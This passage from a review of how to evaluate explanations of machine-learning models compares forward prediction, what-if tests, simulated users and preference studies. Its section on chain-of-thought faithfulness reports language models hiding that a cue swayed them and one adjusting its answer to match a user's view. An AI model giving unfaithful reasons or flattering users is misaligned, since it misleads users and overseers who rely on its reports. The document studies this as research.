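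In one example, the question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would answer 1890. The model's reasoning gave the judge a fact about the passage, which mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the judge then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested how much of the benefit was of this kind by giving the judge one model's reasoning and having it predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24 points when it predicted Llama's answers and by an average of 18 points when it predicted those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore seems to have come from information about the task that would help in predicting any of the models. The study had no human participants and does not establish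 how closely a judge's predictions resemble human thinking.

Mayne and colleagues found a clearer sign that a model's explanations carry information about that model. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from real datasets, such as two patients who differ in no more than two attributes. Five language models predicted the answer for the second case, with and without the explanation for the first. To allow for different starting points, Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

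(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Explanations improved predictions by 4 to 11 percentage points, which was 11% to 37% of the possible gain. Hong and Roth's participants achieved 5% of the possible gain by the same formula, though they answered different questions about an older model. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

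Between 5% and 15% of the explanations left all five predictors with the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues compared each prediction with a single answer from the model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating one run as decisive, because a language model may give a different answer and explanation when asked the same question again. A wrong prediction can therefore result from chance variation in the model rather than from a misleading explanation.

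In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected 30 responses to each version of a prompt to measure how often a behaviour occurred. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. A judge had to predict whether such an edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve the judge's predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

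### Training models to be predictable

Researchers can also reward a model for writing explanations that make its answers easier to predict. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) first add a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The model reasons and answers with the cue present. A second language model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer and predicts what the first would answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

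The training discourages the model from hiding that it has followed a cue, but not from following it. In one example, a user describes eating her husband's last doughnut and suggests that this wasn't wrong. The trained model first gives reasons for thinking it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to match her view. The simulator can now predict that the answer would be different without her suggestion.

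Before training, simulators detected 12% of the cases in one dataset where a cue changed the model's answer. After training, they detected 87% and raised a false alarm in fewer than 3% of the cases where the cue made no difference. Hase and Potts also combine the two kinds of accuracy into one score, which rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets.

When the follow-ups were ordinary related questions, the improvement was only about two points. These were hard cases, because Hase and Potts had chosen follow-ups on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer. They were also harder because the model's answer could depend on anything in its reasoning, whereas with a cue the simulator only has to decide whether the cue mattered.

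On two of the four datasets, this small gain came from training making the model's answers more consistent, not from better explanations. The simulator's predictions would have improved just as much if it had seen only the answers. Someone who measured accuracy only with explanations would wrongly attribute the gain to them. On the other two datasets, the explanations did become more useful, and their contribution to the simulator's accuracy rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 on one and to 3 on the other.

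The models' learning was narrow in other ways too. Training on cues did not help with ordinary follow-ups, or vice versa. Training on cues raised the combined score from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts used only language models as simulators, so it is unknown whether people would find the new reasoning easier to use.

Karvonen and colleagues instead trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved on kinds of cases they had not seen in training, including prompts from a different source and questions with cues. Training them to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful to a person trying to understand a model, because a model that can only answer yes or no about a proposed edit helps someone who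 already suspects that the parameter names matter, but not someone who has no idea what to change.

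## What does the gap mean for judging whether an explanation works?

Researchers should judge an explanation by the task that people will use it for. A score on forward prediction, good or poor, doesn't show whether people can reason about changes. People's opinions of an explanation are an even weaker guide, because people don't reliably prefer the explanations that help them. Forward prediction is still a clear test that is easy to run, and it is the right one for some uses.

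### Different explanations for different tasks

Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked which properties of an explanation suit which task. All their explanations were weights, but of different types:

- **Faithful** weights reproduce the model's output as closely as possible for inputs near the one they explain.
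- **Sparse** weights are zero for all but two attributes, so people have less to read and calculate.
- **Robust** weights change little between similar inputs. If two nearby inputs x and x′ have weights w and w′, the measure is the largest value of ‖w − w′‖ / ‖x − x′‖, and lower is better. The robust weights in this study scored zero because they were the same for every input.

A fourth type was both sparse and robust.

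An explanation often can't have all these properties at once. One of the study's models adds a small ripple to a straight trend. For an attribute x with a trend of 20, the output is

f(x) = 20x + 5 sin(20x).

The ripple repeats about every 0.31 units and is steep enough to make the output fall during part of each cycle. At x = 0.16, for example, the slope is about −80. Faithful weights follow the ripple, so the weight there is strongly negative, while the robust weight is 20 everywhere.

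Whether the local slope or the robust weight is more useful depends on the size of the change. If x rises from 0.16 to 0.18, the output falls from 2.9 to 1.4, as the local slope implies. If x rises from 0.16 to 0.46 instead, the output rises by 7.4, to 10.3. The robust weight implies a rise of 6, which is close, while the local slope implies a fall of 24.

The what-if questions in the study seem to have used large changes. In one, an alien's core temperature dropped by 15, which is nearly 50 ripples if the screen used the same units as the formula. The ripples can't move the output by more than 10 in total, so over a change that large the trend decides the answer, even for an attribute with a weight of 1. Questions about changes of 0.02 would have favoured the faithful weights.

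Participants also only had to say whether the alien's risk score would go up or down. They needed to know the direction of the change and the sign of the weight, but not the distance to a decision boundary.

Before recruiting anyone, Nofshin and colleagues ran the study on simulated users, which were decision trees two levels deep, trained on ten examples. Their inputs were rounded to one significant figure. For forward prediction, one version could multiply every value by its weight and add the results, while the other could do this only for the two largest weights, to imitate someone with little time or patience. They tried both versions with three tasks and three models, then chose four of the 18 combinations to test on people.

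| Task | Best explanation for simulated users | Result for all human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a doctor used a forbidden measurement | Faithful | Faithful beat every other type |
| What-if prediction | Robust | Robust reliably beat only sparse |
| Forward prediction, no time pressure | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful reliably beat only sparse-and-robust |
| Forward prediction, time pressure | Sparse | No reliable differences |

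The human results come from 156 people who passed comprehension checks, out of 287 recruited. Each group had about ten people, who studied ten examples with answers and then answered 30 questions. Of the 17 differences between explanations that the simulation predicted, seven held among all participants and none was reversed.

Nofshin and colleagues noticed that some people scored nearly 30 out of 30 while others scored about 15, as if guessing, so it made sense to look separately at those who had found a strategy. When they kept only the better-scoring half of each group, 13 of the 17 differences held, including the advantage of robust weights in what-if prediction and of sparse weights under time pressure. But this leaves about five people per group. Selecting people by score also makes each group look more uniform than it was, so the p-values overstate the evidence.

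The human tests also used the rippling model for what-if questions and a different model, which uses a single attribute at a time, for forward questions. The results therefore can't show that the best explanation of one model changes with the task. The hotel-review experiment by Arora and colleagues is better evidence for that. The same people saw the same explanation of the same classifier, and it helped them flip labels but not predict them. A researcher who had tested only forward prediction would have concluded that the explanation didn't work.

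### What simulated users can and can't screen out

Testing every explanation on every task with people would be expensive. SimEvals, a method from Chen and colleagues' 2022 paper on simulated studies, reduces the number of explanations to test by first giving the participants' task to an algorithm. The algorithm learns from some cases with the right answers, then answers the rest. The researcher repeats this for each explanation and tests the most promising ones on people.

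Chen and colleagues tested counterfactual reasoning by asking participants whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its price. Participants saw the item's height, length and price. Every item had its own pricing model, so there was no general rule about length to learn. Most groups also saw a score for each measurement from LIME, SHAP or a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each attribute. The 20 people in each group answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The closest comparison is with an algorithm trained on 16 examples.

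| Explanation | Algorithm correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

The simulation correctly picked out LIME, the only explanation that helped people. LIME's weight approximates the slope of the price near the item, so people can answer the question from its sign. SHAP's score instead measures how much the item's current length contributes to its price compared with the average. Suppose the price is 30 − (length − 12)², and lengths from 7 to 17 are equally common. An item with a length of 13 has a price of 29, which is 7.3 above average. SHAP would give its length a score of +7.3, but making the item longer would lower the price.

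For forward prediction, the algorithm scored 94% with LIME, 89% with Anchor and 82% with no explanation after 16 examples. Chen and colleagues compare these results with human scores from Hase and Bansal's study, which fall in the same order (82%, 76% and 71%). But those human scores are for census records and combine forward prediction with what-if prediction. On forward prediction alone, LIME did not reliably improve people's accuracy. The simulation's success at predicting how people perform on forward prediction is therefore less certain than its success with the furniture.

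A third task reversed the ranking of the explanations. Participants had to say whether a model that predicts income had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age replaced some high earners' real ages. They saw plots that combined the explanations of 1,000 predictions. They were right 67% of the time with SHAP and 64% with the GAM, but only 48% with LIME, which was not reliably better than seeing the model's outputs alone. The algorithm had also done better with SHAP and the GAM. LIME describes how the model behaves near one input, which suits a question about lengthening a table but not finding a fault across the whole dataset.

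The algorithm's results show whether an explanation contains the answer, but people may still fail to find it. With LIME, the algorithm reached 93% after only four examples. Many people learned to use LIME's scores during the practice questions, but others never did. In pilot studies, people struggled when items had three or more measurements, so Chen and colleagues reduced them to two. They also found that a fuller description of the scores led people to assume that a positive score for length meant a longer item would cost more. An algorithm that learns only from examples doesn't have these difficulties, because it uses no instructions and can process all the numbers at once.

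Leaving out human limits can also change which explanation looks best. In the simulation by Nofshin and colleagues, faithful weights and sparse weights worked equally well for forward prediction when the simulated user could do all the arithmetic, but sparse weights worked better when it couldn't. A researcher who simulated only the user without limits would have had no reason to prefer the sparse weights.

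Even with a limit on arithmetic, however, a simulated user doesn't reason like a person. Four participants looked for aliens whose measurements matched the weights, as if the weights were target values. Three multiplied and added, as they would for forward prediction, although the task was different. Others ignored the explanations and made up rules from the ten examples. People can also do better than a simulation. In the forbidden-measurement task, the simulated users learned a threshold that was too high, while many people just checked whether the weight was zero.

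### Preferences and real decisions

User studies of explanations are common. Nofshin and colleagues cite a survey by Rong and colleagues that found 97 papers with such studies at leading venues over five years. The problem is that many studies use an artificial task or ask for opinions, on the assumption that the results will carry over to real decisions.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. Its explanation either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people judged the meals themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

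| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction: correct | 64% | 64% |
| Forward prediction: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Own judgement, AI right: correct | 78% | 81% |
| Own judgement, AI wrong: correct | 63% | 48% |
| Own judgement: preferred by | 37% | 63% |

People predicted the AI's answers equally well whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients. When people made their own judgements, seeing similar meals made them much better at overruling the AI's mistakes, yet most of them preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more. Most people who had only predicted the AI's answers preferred the similar meals.

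Which explanation is better depends on how often the AI is wrong. Similar meals raised the share of correct judgements by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 when it was right, although the drop was not statistically significant. If we take both figures as given, similar meals lead to more correct judgements overall when the AI is wrong more than one time in six, and the simulated AI was wrong one time in four. For a more accurate AI, the ingredient lists might be better, and the forward scores and preferences would not show this.

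Buçinca and colleagues suggest that forward prediction forces people to study an explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's advice. In a small follow-up that fits this idea, 11 people made their own judgements while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the forward-prediction experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. What-if prediction and change finding also make people attend to the model, so the same concern applies to them. Buçinca and colleagues tested neither task, so their study doesn't show that counterfactual tests are a better guide to real decisions.

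Their forward-prediction test was also poorly designed. Participants saw each meal's true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%, while participants scored 64%. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by balancing the cases where the model was right and wrong. A balanced test might have detected a difference between the two explanations, so the failure to find one may be partly due to this design rather than to forward prediction itself.

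Opinions can also mislead because people overestimate how much they learn from an explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts the risk of a chronic disease. These were the model itself (a decision tree or a logistic regression), a bar chart of each attribute's overall importance, a map of how the prediction changed as two attributes varied, and a counterfactual explanation, which gave glucose and BMI values that would have led to a prediction of low risk.

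For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to settle only one of them. For the bar chart, one unsettled statement was that raising a person's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk. Participants couldn't infer the answer to this what-if question from the chart, because it shows how much an attribute matters but not in which direction.

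People found it harder to recognise what an explanation left out than to understand what it contained. The bar chart and the map were the easiest to understand, but people also read too much into them most often. Counterfactual explanations and the models themselves were harder to understand but led to fewer unjustified conclusions. People who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who correctly said they couldn't tell.

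Self-ratings have been uninformative about counterfactual reasoning. Hase and Bansal found no clear link between ratings and what-if accuracy, and participants in a study by Waterschoot and colleagues still rated their understanding highly after getting nearly half the change-finding questions wrong. This could be because someone who looks at a clear chart of important attributes may feel ready to answer what-if questions and not notice that the chart omits the direction of each effect. Researchers can uncover that mistake by asking a what-if question, but not by asking whether the chart is easy to understand.

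### When forward prediction is enough

Researchers have good reason to keep using forward prediction. Each question has one right answer and usually a known chance level, and the researcher doesn't have to choose which changes to ask about. That choice matters a great deal in counterfactual tests. On the rippling model, one explanation would do better on small changes and another on large ones. In change finding, the score also depends on how far the sliders move and whether any single change can work. Realistic tests avoid some of these problems, but Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that they are expensive and could slow research down.

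Some uses don't require people to imagine a different input. A nurse who works with a diagnostic model needs to know when its output is likely to be wrong for her patient. If she can predict the model's output and has her own view of the patient, she can anticipate a disagreement without knowing which change in blood pressure would reverse the diagnosis.

Even then, an average score isn't enough. In the meal experiment, people predicted 64% of the AI's answers overall but only about 40% when its explanations were wrong, which implies about 72% when they were right. People who assume a model is correct will do well on most cases but fail on those where they need to anticipate an error. A forward-prediction test for this purpose should report people's scores on the model's mistakes separately.

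### Matching the test to the use

The table suggests a test for each of four common uses. Each test should include a control group that does the same task without the explanation.

| Use | What the person needs to know | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a score | Whether the output follows from the recorded facts | Forward prediction |
| Contesting a decision | Whether correcting a fact would change the output, or whether the model used something it shouldn't have | What-if prediction, or spotting a forbidden attribute |
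| Seeking a different outcome | Which possible change would be enough | Change finding, scored against the model |
| Debugging | Where the model goes wrong, and why | Forward prediction on the model's errors, what-if prediction, and detecting planted faults |

The toy bank shows why checking a score and contesting it need different tests. Suppose the refused applicant finds that the bank recorded her debt incorrectly. She can confirm that the refusal follows from the recorded facts by running the formula on them. To decide whether the mistake is worth contesting, she needs to know what the model would do with the correct figure. If she really owes £4,000 and not £10,000, the total rises from −24 to −6 and the bank still refuses. If she owes £2,000, the total reaches zero and the bank approves. Someone who knew only that less debt helps couldn't tell these cases apart, so a test for contesting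 should ask people to predict whether the decision changes, not just which way the total moves.

A complaint that the bank used a forbidden attribute, such as gender, calls for another kind of explanation. Nofshin and colleagues compare a rejected applicant, who may want to see only the most influential attributes, with an employee checking that a bank has obeyed the law, who needs to see every attribute the model used. In one of their models, the forbidden attribute sometimes had a weight of only 0.05, so a sparse explanation that keeps only the two largest weights would omit it. The applicant's explanation could therefore be useless to the employee, even for the same decision.

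When people want a different outcome, the right change-finding test depends on whether they can try again. An applicant with an online calculator can adjust her figures until the answer changes, so a test with live feedback, like the hotel-review experiment, fits her situation. An applicant who must wait six months before reapplying has to get the size of the change right the first time, so her situation needs a test without feedback. Both tests should allow only changes the person could actually make.

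If a bank only wants to give usable advice, it can test whether people follow a counterfactual explanation and get the loan. To claim that its customers understand the model, it should test them on new cases without the explanation.

The control group matters especially in debugging, because the model's outputs may reveal a fault without any explanation. Chen and colleagues used an algorithm to simulate the search for a model trained on dog photographs with scrambled labels. The algorithm detected the fault more than 95% of the time when given the photographs and the model's outputs. When the outputs were replaced with saliency maps, which show the pixels that influenced the model, it was right only 50% to 65% of the time. A developer looking for this fault would do better to check the model's predicted labels than its saliency maps.
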